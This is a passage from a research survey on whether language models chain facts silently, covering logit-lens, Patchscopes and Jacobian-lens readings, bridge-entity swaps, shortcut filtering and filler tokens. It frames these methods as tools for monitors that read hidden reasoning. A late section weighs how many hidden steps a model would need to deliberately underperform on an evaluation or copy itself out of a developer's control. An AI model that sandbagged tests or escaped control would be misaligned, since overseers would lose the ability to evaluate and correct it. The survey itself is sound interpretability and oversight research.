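By early 2024, researchers had traced such chains step by step only in small models trained on artificial data. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for them in three sizes of Meta's model LLaMA-2. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each has a one-hop partner that names the bridge entity outright, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

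To measure recall of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, at layer $\ell$, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of "Stevie", the first token of his name. They called this score $\text{Recall}_\ell$. Because "Stevie" has some probability after any mention of a singer, they also scored prompts that don't describe Stevie Wonder, changing either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They then counted how often the original wording scored higher. If the description made no difference, that would happen half the time.

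For the second hop, they needed to know whether the model uses the bridge entity once it has recalled it. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities after the one-hop prompt and $q$ those after the two-hop prompt. Their consistency score is

$$\text{Consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

and a higher score means more similar predictions. It still works when the model has its facts wrong. If the model believes that Stevie Wonder's mother is Mary, then answering "Mary" to both prompts is consistent, and suggests that both answers come from the same stored fact.

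They then nudged the activation in the direction that raises recall fastest, and checked whether consistency rose too:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha \nabla \text{Recall}_\ell, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\text{Consistency}\,\Big|_{\alpha=0} > 0 \;?$$

Chance is again one half, which they confirmed on a model with random weights. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the layer where that share was highest.

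| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Recall is higher than with another relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Raising recall raises consistency | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using that information. This fits an earlier finding by Press and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, that as models get larger, they improve faster on single facts than on questions that combine them.

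With the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both the song test and the consistency test, compared with 25% by chance. This is weaker evidence of a chain than the comparison with chance suggests, because multiplying the separate pass rates (0.71 × 0.64) already gives 45%. Prompts that passed one test seem to have been hardly more likely than others to pass the second. Results also varied widely between types of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts. One type asks for the president of a country identified by its national anthem, and for that type the recall test with another anthem scored 0.92 or higher in all three models.

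The second test is weak because it records only whether consistency rises, not by how much. A nudge with almost no effect counts as much as one that changes the answer. The recall score has a different problem, which is that its clearest result in the smallest model came at the last layer, where the logit lens just gives the probability that "Stevie" is the next word. However, Yang and colleagues point out that they may have underestimated how often the models chain facts, because they looked for one route through one layer at a time.

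### Where the bridge appears, and when it comes too late

A few months later, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked in *Hopping Too Late* where in the network each hop takes place. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 questions and, for each model, removed those it could answer with part of the question missing, for example by giving Yoko Ono for "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". More than 70,000 remained for each of six models, and the experiments used samples of a few hundred.

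The model answered some of the sampled questions correctly. In the other samples, it could recall each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. For example, it could recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, but it gave the wrong answer when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

To read the bridge entity, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own activation. They saved the activation at "Imagine" and ran the model on a second prompt, which lists a few names with a short description of each (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with an "x". They replaced the activation at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the text. They repeated this for every layer of the second run, with three continuations each, and counted the activation as encoding John Lennon if at least one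 continuation from any layer was about him.

They also looked for the answer, Yoko Ono, at the last token of the question. The table gives the results for questions answered correctly, including the average layer at which each name first became readable. I explain the last column, which concerns the failures, below the table.

| Model | Layers | Bridge read at first entity | Answer read at last token | Failures that back-patching could repair |
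|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 41–42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 32–36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 39–47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56–66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 62–63% |

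In all six models, the bridge entity became readable before the answer did. The information also has to move from "Imagine" to the end of the question. When Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" for seven layers in a row, the answer often changed. Using this test and two ways of reading the last token, they detected the transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

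The exact layers are uncertain, because Patchscopes may make the bridge entity seem to appear earlier than it does. An activation inserted at an early layer of the second prompt still passes through most of the network. If it contains only "performer of Imagine", the remaining layers might work out "John Lennon" from that. Biran and colleagues argue, however, that if the model can extract the name from the activation in one prompt, it can probably do so while answering the question too. Their results do explain why Yang and colleagues found recall clearest in late layers. The logit lens could find the bridge entity only in those layers, even when Patchscopes had found it much earlier.

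This order suggests why a model might fail to combine two facts it has learned. Suppose a 32-layer model looks up Lennon's spouse at layer 12, but identifies Lennon only at layer 15. By then, the layer that could supply "Yoko Ono" has already run. Back-patching tests this idea. The experimenter copies the activation from layer 15 into layer 8 at the same position and runs the rest of the network again. The information about Lennon is now present when layer 12 runs.

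Some choice of layers repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on whether the patch was at the first entity or the last token. One working pair of layers was enough to count as a repair, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some repairs may be luck. The experimenter also had to know the right answer to recognise a repair. Back-patching gives the model extra layers of computation, which might help even if the bridge entity had not appeared too late. The direct evidence on timing is mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in the failures than in the questions answered correctly for four of the six models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

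*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) has reopened the question of whether the hops follow the order of the layers, using questions with up to four hops.

### Swapping the bridge

Neither of these studies replaced one bridge entity with another to see whether the answer changed to match. Li and colleagues came close in 2024 when they read the bridge entity with the logit lens and patched along its direction to redirect the answer. Gurnee and colleagues developed the idea further in 2026 with the Jacobian lens and the swap that changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

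For each prompt, the researchers first checked that the lens showed the intermediate concept in the middle layers. They then swapped it for another concept at every token position. A swap counted as a success only if the answer that fits the new concept was the model's top prediction. This criterion is demanding because a clumsy intervention could easily stop the model from saying 8, but would be unlikely to make it say 6, the number of legs on an ant.

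On 50 two-hop prompts, the swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each replacement was drawn at random from the same category as the original. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often on all three models.

They also tried removing concepts instead of replacing them. At each token, they deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next, since deleting those might have removed the answer itself. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected tasks such as sentiment classification. So the swaps weren't just creating a route to the answer that the model doesn't normally use.

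In another example, a prompt in Chinese asks for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model seems to find the opposite partly in English and then translate it. But Nanda would expect the English and Chinese tokens for the same word to have similar directions. If so, swapping the English word also partly swaps the Chinese one, which changes the answer directly.

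### Whether the bridge already contains the answer

The same worry applies to the spider example. If the "spider" vector contains a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", the swap would raise the score for "6" even if the model never looks up how many legs the animal has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by applying two kinds of swap at different depths. One replaced the bridge entity (spider with ant), and the other replaced the answer (8 with 6). If the bridge swap works only because it also carries some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. If the model first identifies the spider and then looks up its number of legs, the bridge swap should take effect earlier, because changing the animal works only before the lookup and there is little of an answer to swap until afterward. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect a median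 of about 17 percent earlier in the network than the answer swap.

Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might work out in parallel that champagne suggests something French and that the answer should be a capital city, then add the two together, rather than identify France as a country and look up its capital. "Frenchness" plus "capital city" would give Paris, just as "Frenchness" plus "country" would give France. This would also explain why swapping France for China changed the model's answers about capitals, languages and continents.

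He thinks this is unlikely, again because of depth. If France and Paris were both mostly Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well. But in the layers between the bridge and the answer, swapping the bridge was much more effective than swapping the answer. On some of the prompts he examined in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps did work about equally well, as the Frenchness account predicts. The 17 percent is also a median, so some of Sonnet's own answers may still come about this way.

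### A bridge direction built without the lens

So far, both the readings and the directions to swap have come from the J-lens. A second control starts from directions built without it. For each bridge entity, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe by subtraction, using prompts that hint at the entity in different ways.

They then split each probe into two parts, as they had split concept directions in the naming experiment. One was the part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce, which held roughly 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the other was the remainder. They repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts, where the model had to reason with the concept instead of naming it.

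| What the experimenters swapped | Answer changed to match the new bridge |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

The small J-space part did as well as the J-lens vectors themselves and more than twice as well as the much larger remainder, which succeeded 28% of the time. That is still a high rate for a part that is supposed to lie outside the space the model reasons with. In the naming experiment, the remainder succeeded only 5% of the time.

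As in that experiment, the remainder affected the answer mostly by changing the J-space. When the experimenters clamped the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values, success fell to 6%.

The clamp covered only the tokens that made up the probe's J-space part and the name of the concept. The remaining 6% may therefore come from related J-lens vectors that the clamp missed, or from a route that bypasses the J-space.

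### A rhyme chosen before it is written

The intermediate concept can also be a word that the model plans to write later. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and it completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it.

The swap shows that the model uses the word it represents in advance. The reading alone might only be a good forecast of how the line will end. When the experimenters replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The word before the rhyme changed too, although they hadn't touched "coming" or "morning". Nanda takes this to mean that the model first represents the last word of the line and then works out what should lead up to it.

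The model eventually writes the rhyme it planned, so the experimenter can check the reading against that word instead of assuming which word the model should have planned. But this is one couplet, and the poetry experiment was among those that failed in Nanda's replication on Qwen.

A decision can also be an intermediate concept. Another prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and described the latest outcome as having made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the final full stop, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Both options are in the prompt, so if the lens were only echoing its wording, it would have shown both. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the answer in both directions. Nanda finds this case particularly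 convincing because he sees no good reason for a full stop to carry that decision unless the model is going to use it.

### What a failed swap may mean

On the 50 two-hop prompts, 30% of swaps failed on the two larger models and 46% on Haiku. In some of these cases the model may have answered without a bridge entity, but a swap can also fail for several other reasons.

The bridge entity may be only weakly represented along its J-lens vector, as number words were in the experiment with words named in the prompt. When a swap failed there, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often appeared lower on its list of predictions. This suggests the swap pushed in the right direction but not far enough.

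The model may also hold the concept in a direction that the J-lens vector matches poorly. This happens with names that take several tokens. For example, swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" doesn't turn Tchaikovsky into Beethoven. Long names can't explain the failures on the 50 prompts, because Gurnee and colleagues chose only single-token bridge entities, but a single-token vector can also be a poor match. Nanda expects the mismatch to do more harm in a swap than in a reading, because the swap leaves part of the old concept in place and adds the new vector's errors.

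It is also possible that the swap worked but the model never learned the relevant fact about the replacement. After a swap to "ant", for example, the model can't answer reliably unless it has learned how many legs an ant has.

A successful swap is therefore much more informative than a failed one. To interpret a failure, an experimenter would need to know beforehand whether the model could have answered without the bridge entity, and that depends on which facts it learned together in training.

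## Why studies start with one unspoken step

Most studies of unspoken reasoning start with a single intermediate concept, as in a two-hop question, although the reasoning a safety monitor would need to follow probably has several. Researchers seldom explain why. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason for stopping at one. The models they tested answered so few two-hop questions without writing out the steps that adding another step might have left no successes to study.

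*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives a different reason. Combining two facts is so basic that if models can't do it silently, they probably can't do anything more complex silently either. They would then have to write out any complicated plan, where an overseer could read it.

Other reasons follow from how the reading and swapping methods work. These are inferences, not arguments that either group makes.

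### What one step makes easier

With one step, the experimenter has a single known concept to look for. A chain of three concepts would give three known targets only if the model goes through all of them. For example, the expected steps for completing "The capital of the country where the author of *Don Quixote* was born is" are Cervantes and then Spain. But a model could also go through Alcalá de Henares, the town where he was born, or link the novel directly to Spain without representing Cervantes. If a lens doesn't show "Cervantes", it may have missed the concept, or the model may not have used it.

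The steps don't have to appear in the expected order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each concept became readable at the last token of a question. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the three intermediate concepts became readable at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average, and the final answer at layer 4.2. A person would work through the question in the opposite order. Patchscopes can complete part of an inference itself, so the figures don't prove that the model had the answer by layer 4. But an experimenter who accepted readings only in the order of the hops would have rejected many of these.

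One step also makes it easier to test whether the model uses the concept. If spider is the only intermediate concept, the experimenter can test it with a single swap, since replacing spider with ant should change the answer from 8 to 6. If the chain instead runs from A to B to the answer, getting the right new answer after replacing A shows that A matters, but not that it acts through B. The experimenter also has to check that replacing A changes the reading of B, that replacing B alone changes the answer, and that replacing A while holding B fixed leaves the answer unchanged. Single swaps often fail because the intervention was clumsy, and any of these checks can fail for the same reason.

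Finally, reading errors compound. Suppose a lens reads each step correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. It then reads all three steps of a chain correctly only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time. But errors may not be independent, since a prompt that causes an error at one step may also cause one at the next. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 40%, if no two errors fall on the same prompt, to 80%, if the errors at all three steps always fall on the same prompts. This reason is weaker than the others because it matters only when someone needs the whole chain, and a study that scores each step separately can report 80% for each.

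### Shortcuts between the first term and the last

It is hard to establish that a model has taken even one unspoken step. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a prompt asks where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and ends with "the country of". The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention her and the United States together, so a model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born. Yang and colleagues call this a subject-object shortcut. A model can also ignore Johansson and complete "the country of" with a country that often follows those words, which is a relation-object shortcut.

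Such shortcuts are often available. Yang and colleagues checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities against Dolma, a public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the first term and the answer appeared together somewhere in the collection. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't use the shortcut, though the overlap doesn't prove that it did.

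They then built a new set of questions, excluding as many shortcuts as they could. They chose well-known facts whose combination rarely comes up in ordinary text, and left out cases such as the University of Washington, whose name reveals its country. This produced about 100,000 candidates. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and dropped every question whose first term and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names, which left 7,232. Most developers don't release their training data, so these collections were a stand-in for what the models had been trained on. The researchers therefore also used Google Search to check whether the first term and answer appeared together, and models still did well on certain types of question after this stricter check.

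The last exclusions depended on the model. Like Biran and colleagues, they discarded questions that a model could answer even when part of the prompt, such as Johansson's name, was missing. They also discarded questions where the model wrote out the year before answering. Of the remaining questions, they counted only those where the model could give both facts when asked for each separately. Their score is the share of these questions that the model answered correctly.

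| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it could write out its reasoning. Models scored about three times higher on average on an unfiltered comparison set with a similar mix of question types than on the filtered set. A researcher who ignored shortcuts would therefore have greatly overestimated how often models chain two facts.

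The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so the overall scores in the first row of the table mostly repeat the scores for years in the third. The high scores for countries are based on only 166 questions. That sample is small partly because people and universities so often appear in the same documents as facts about their countries.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because their training text presents facts about countries together more often. The exclusions don't rule this out, because they remove only documents that mention both a particular university and its country's anthem. The model may still have learned to go from that country to its anthem in many other contexts.

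The best evidence that a model can chain facts it has never seen together comes from OLMo 7B, whose developers publish its training data in order. Yang and colleagues followed the model through 557 saved stages of training. They found that it chained facts this way in only 12 of the 110 cases where it knew both facts at some point and probably wasn't guessing. In those 12, it first learned the two separate facts and later began to answer the combined question, although the first term and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence.

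### Teaching a model invented facts

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains about fictional characters, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on both facts in every chain, in separate documents and 30 different phrasings. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn what such questions require. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains. The models could not have seen a person in these chains together with the spouse's birthplace, so they would have to identify the spouse to answer correctly.

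The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they performed at chance without written steps. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct city, which was no higher than that of cities taken at random from other answers.

Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this in two ways. They first considered a cause that *Hopping Too Late* proposes for some failures, which is that the model looks up the second fact before it has identified the bridge entity. If new facts were stored in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50% instead of at chance. They tested it anyway by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24,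 but accuracy stayed at chance.

They also tried to train the bridge entity into the activations directly. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the right answer, however it gets there. They added a penalty at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bridge}} = -\log\,\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))_{\text{Hay}}$$

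The second term uses the logit lens as a training target. It is small when the lens gives "Hay" a high probability at that point, and $c$ sets its weight. Another version rewarded the activation for resembling the vector the model uses to represent "Hay" as an input token.

Neither version helped. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, so the model had memorised which name to represent for each training question instead of learning how to work out a spouse. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the model would have used the bridge entity if it had represented it. Balesni and colleagues also note that the penalty encourages the model to represent the bridge entity but not to use it. A better objective would also require the answer to depend on it.

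Llama 3 8B did answer some combined questions under easier conditions, when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other chains. The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining, because a document that mentions Russ and Showing together gives the model the kind of shortcut that the invented facts were meant to exclude.

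The more important success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training, but no training text linked him to Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it answered the combined question correctly about 20% of the time. A model that always combined the facts it knew would have scored about 65%, so 20% is a substantial share of what was possible. This experiment used only Llama 3 8B, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could do the same.

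Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts can't explain this result, but there may be a small exception. In another set, Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland and has a common Finnish surname, so the model might have connected her with Finland anyway, though nothing in her name suggests Scala.

### Why a model may fail to use the bridge

Oddly, the model could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Balesni and colleagues suspect this is because the bridge entity has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To look up where Hay was born, it needs "Hay" as an input, and a vector that works as one may not work as the other. Writing the name down solves the problem because the written word becomes an ordinary input.

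Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using a small network trained from scratch on artificial facts. The network learned every fact separately, but its training combined only some of them into two-hop chains. The table shows its results on new chains.

| First fact practised in chains | Second fact practised in chains | Result on new chains |
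|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Learned fully |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Success depends on whether the network has used the second fact as the second half of a chain before. The problem isn't the bridge entity, which the logit lens found by layer 5 of this eight-layer network. The researchers also took the bridge entity's vector from a fact the network had never practised in a chain and patched it into a familiar chain. Late in training, the network could use that vector to reach the right answer.

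The failure seems to lie in the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it on to the output. In a chain, the upper layers have to look something up. Zhang and colleagues trained them further on single facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. This greatly improved performance on the chains that had failed, although the training included no new chains.

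This could explain the results with Llama 3. The model has had many chances to use real facts about Scala as the second half of a chain, but none to use Hay's birthplace that way. This is only a plausible explanation, because Zhang and colleagues studied a tiny network and don't connect their account to the half-invented chains. It could be tested by making the first fact real and the second invented, in which case their account predicts that the model should fail.

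So a question isn't necessarily a good test of a lens, even if the model knows both facts. When the model answers wrongly, it may have represented the bridge entity but failed to use it, or it may never have represented it. An experimenter can't tell which happened from the wrong answer alone.

### How many steps models can take

Studying longer chains also requires models that can complete them. Swapping a concept to see whether the answer changes accordingly is most informative on questions the model normally gets right. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published measurements of how often models correctly answer multi-hop questions without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. On four-hop questions, every model he tested was at or near chance.

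With Opus 4, a hundred three-hop questions would therefore leave about seven successes to study, and lucky guesses and shortcuts make up a larger share when there are so few. Four-hop questions would leave almost none. In January, this was a strong reason to stay with one unspoken step.

By September it was weaker. An informal post on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, compared OpenAI's models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops, including some uncommon facts, and Sol's at two to three. One group of prompts clearly shows the effect of extra steps. Each asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the prompt identifies the capital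 less directly than the one before.

| How the prompt identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" instead of "the Danube" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" instead of "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the drop from 62% to 20% probably comes from the length of the chain. But each row is one question asked 20 or 50 times, so the percentages show how reliably the models answer these particular questions, not how well they answer such questions in general. The author also concedes that Astra may get some answers without going through every step.

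The post suggests that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Facts stored in the early layers would then be available again after the model identifies the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues found that such a loop let their small network complete all four types of chain. However, the post tests only the two models' answers, not their internal computations.

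All these measurements assume that the models answer without hidden written reasoning. Outsiders can't check this directly with closed models, so the Astra post relied on indirect evidence. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every attempt, and Astra still got some of the questions wrong.

### Filler tokens

Greenblatt's best results for Gemini 3 Pro came from placing filler tokens with no relevant content, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. With these tokens, Gemini's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

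Filler can help because the model computes a separate set of activations at every token, even a dot. These extra positions can hold and process information that the final position then reads through attention. This lets the model do more work in parallel, but it doesn't make the network deeper, since information still has to pass through the same number of layers to reach the answer. Earlier models didn't benefit from filler unless they were trained to use it.

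In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens at these positions in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add a number to a remembered fact, such as 93 to Mozart's age at death. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy on this task rose from 54% to about 72%. On two-hop questions about the letters in a name, it rose from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

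To check this, the researchers paired prompts that add the same number to different facts. They replaced the information stored at one prompt's filler positions with the information from its partner's. This moved the partner's answer from 96th to 11th among the model's predictions, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The filler positions therefore carry information that the model uses, though usually not enough to determine the answer alone.

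Brauer and colleagues could also read some of that information. They applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracted the average over other questions, and added up the scores for each token. The intermediate value was among the top two tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. A language-model judge choosing from the top 50 tokens identified the value in 82–94% of cases. The researchers also gave the judge lists with the true value removed, to make sure it wasn't working out the answer from the question.

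But better accuracy with filler isn't by itself evidence of extra reasoning steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. On arithmetic problems with several operations, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57%, but none of the seven open models changed by more than three points. They also tested the open model Qwen3-235B on multiplication with various fillers. The benefit remained even when they stopped the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, so the filler positions can't have been working on the question. They suggest that filler may sometimes help just by changing positions or redistributing attention.

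Filler tokens thus let researchers study longer chains of reasoning, but they also give researchers more token positions to check. When DeepSeek V3 solved systems of equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the answer position. With filler, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across many tokens. Someone who tested a lens only at the end of the question would miss many of them.

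### The case against waiting

The strongest argument for studying longer chains now is that success with one step may not carry over to them. It doesn't always carry over even from one kind of single step to another. GPT-4o usually combined facts correctly when the unspoken step linking them was a country, but rarely when it was a year. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also recovered countries more often than years. If researchers had tested a lens only on countries, they would have misjudged how well it reads single steps, let alone several.

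Balesni and colleagues doubt that trivia questions are representative of the reasoning that matters for safety. A model working out how to exploit a flaw in its training, or how to behave during an evaluation, may already have the relevant facts in its context, so it wouldn't have to retrieve them from memory one after another. A model that fails the question about Russ's spouse might still be good at reasoning silently about its own evaluation. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly, by having an agent attempt a harmful task while another model monitors its written reasoning.

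How much this matters depends on how many steps harmful behaviour needs. The Astra post guesses that a model could deliberately underperform on a test with zero to three steps of hidden reasoning, but would need many more to copy itself out of a developer's control. If these guesses are roughly right, single-step studies are relevant to some simple forms of deception, and models can already manage more steps than those forms require.

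One-step tests are still needed, but researchers don't have to perfect a lens on single steps before trying longer chains, especially now that capable models are available. Arithmetic suits these longer tests because the problem determines the intermediate values. GPT-5.5 answered 99.8% of Baherwani and colleagues' five- to seven-operation problems without written reasoning or filler.

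## Several unspoken steps in one pass: arithmetic and competition problems

A model that works through "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in the usual order needs two intermediate values, 21 from the brackets and 42 from doubling, before it adds 7 to get 49. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave this prompt to Claude Opus 4.5, which answered correctly, and used the Jacobian lens to read its activations at the last token.

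In roughly the first third of the network, the lens showed none of the three numbers. They then rose in its ranking together until around layer 71 on the study's 0–100 scale, where 21 reached first place. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of eight on this scale is only two readings, and the order is more certain than the exact depths. A monitor that read a single layer below 71 would detect all three numbers on the rise and couldn't distinguish the steps from the answer.

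### Checking the order by patching

The lens might show the numbers in this order even if the model didn't use them in this order. To check, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one value at a time, at one layer at a time. For the sum in brackets, they averaged the activations over many prompts where it came to some other number $v$, did the same for prompts where it came to 21, and added the difference:

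$$h_L \leftarrow h_L + \bar{h}_L(\text{sum} = v) - \bar{h}_L(\text{sum} = 21)$$

For example, with $v = 30$, a model that then doubles the sum and adds 7 should answer 67. At each layer $L$, they compared the model's scores for the new answer and for 49.

Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. Replacing 42 changed it around layer 79, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers. These are the depths at which each number had reached the top of the lens's ranking. The patches come from averaged activations, not from the lens, so this agreement is good evidence. As with the bridge swaps, the difference in depth also suggests that the patch for 21 doesn't carry the new final answer.

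### What each operation leaves visible

Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same calculation, estimating how much each reading contributes to later ones. In the graph, "21" and "doubled" both contribute to "42". The model seems to have merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation before applying it. They tested this with the same kind of swap that had replaced "spider" with "ant".

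| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Became the top prediction |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Became the top prediction |
| 7 → another number | Depends on the number | Much more likely, but 49 stayed first |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the number | Almost no change |

The first two rows are the most telling because the same number, 63, led to different answers depending on which value it replaced. The model doubles 63 in one case and only adds 7 to it in the other, so the swap doesn't just push a number towards the output.

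The last row shows that the lens reveals the results of some steps but not all of the working. In the graph, 21 appeared already computed, with some input from "seventeen" and none from 4. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space, the small part of the activation that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce. Most of the influence on the answer also passed through activity that the lens doesn't identify. The researchers chose which parts of the graph to display.

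Another of their analyses suggests how a network can add without naming its operands. They applied the lens to the weights of features that take part in two-digit addition. One feature responds when the last two digits of the sum are 95. On the input side, the lens showed numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. On the output side, the feature promoted numbers ending in 95 and suppressed competing ones. The feature combines a last digit with a rough size. A partial result like "ends in 5" has no token of its own, so someone reading the lens output would at best see a scattered list of numbers.

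### Why the lens misses other numbers

The clear readings of 21 and 42 are surprising given the same study's swaps of number words in the prompt. In those swaps, the J-lens vectors were only weakly present, and no swap worked at normal strength.

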